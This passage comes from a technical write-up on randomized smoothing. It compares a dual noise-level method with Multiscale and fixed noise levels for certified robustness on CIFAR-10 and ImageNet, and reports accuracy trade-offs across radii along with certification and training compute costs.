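The dual method gains 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but Multiscale is eight points ahead at 2.0. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels beats the dual method. The fair argument for the dual method is that an operator must choose one system before knowing the attacker's budget. Compared with σ = 0.5, the dual method loses 0.4 to 4.4 points at radii up to 1.5 and gains 17 points at 2.0.

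This trade-off depends largely on the candidate noise levels. With only 0.25 and 0.5 as candidates and no fine-tuning, the dual method reached 78.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points more than σ = 0.5 alone, but lost one to three points at radii between 0.5 and 1.25. Adding 0.75 to the original three levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius. One likely reason is that the estimator has to choose a level based on copies with σ_e = 1.0, where noise hides much of the detail needed to estimate how much noise an image can tolerate.

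Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, 60% more than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Multiscale averaged 20.2 seconds but needed up to 42.2 for images that went through all three levels. On ImageNet, training takes more compute than certification. Labelling the training images with their best noise levels took 128 cards 42 hours, about 5,400 GPU-hours, and training the estimator took about 500 more. The whole CIFAR-10 pipeline took about 20 GPU-hours. In tests on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues cut the compute for labelling by up to 80% with little loss by using only part of the training set.
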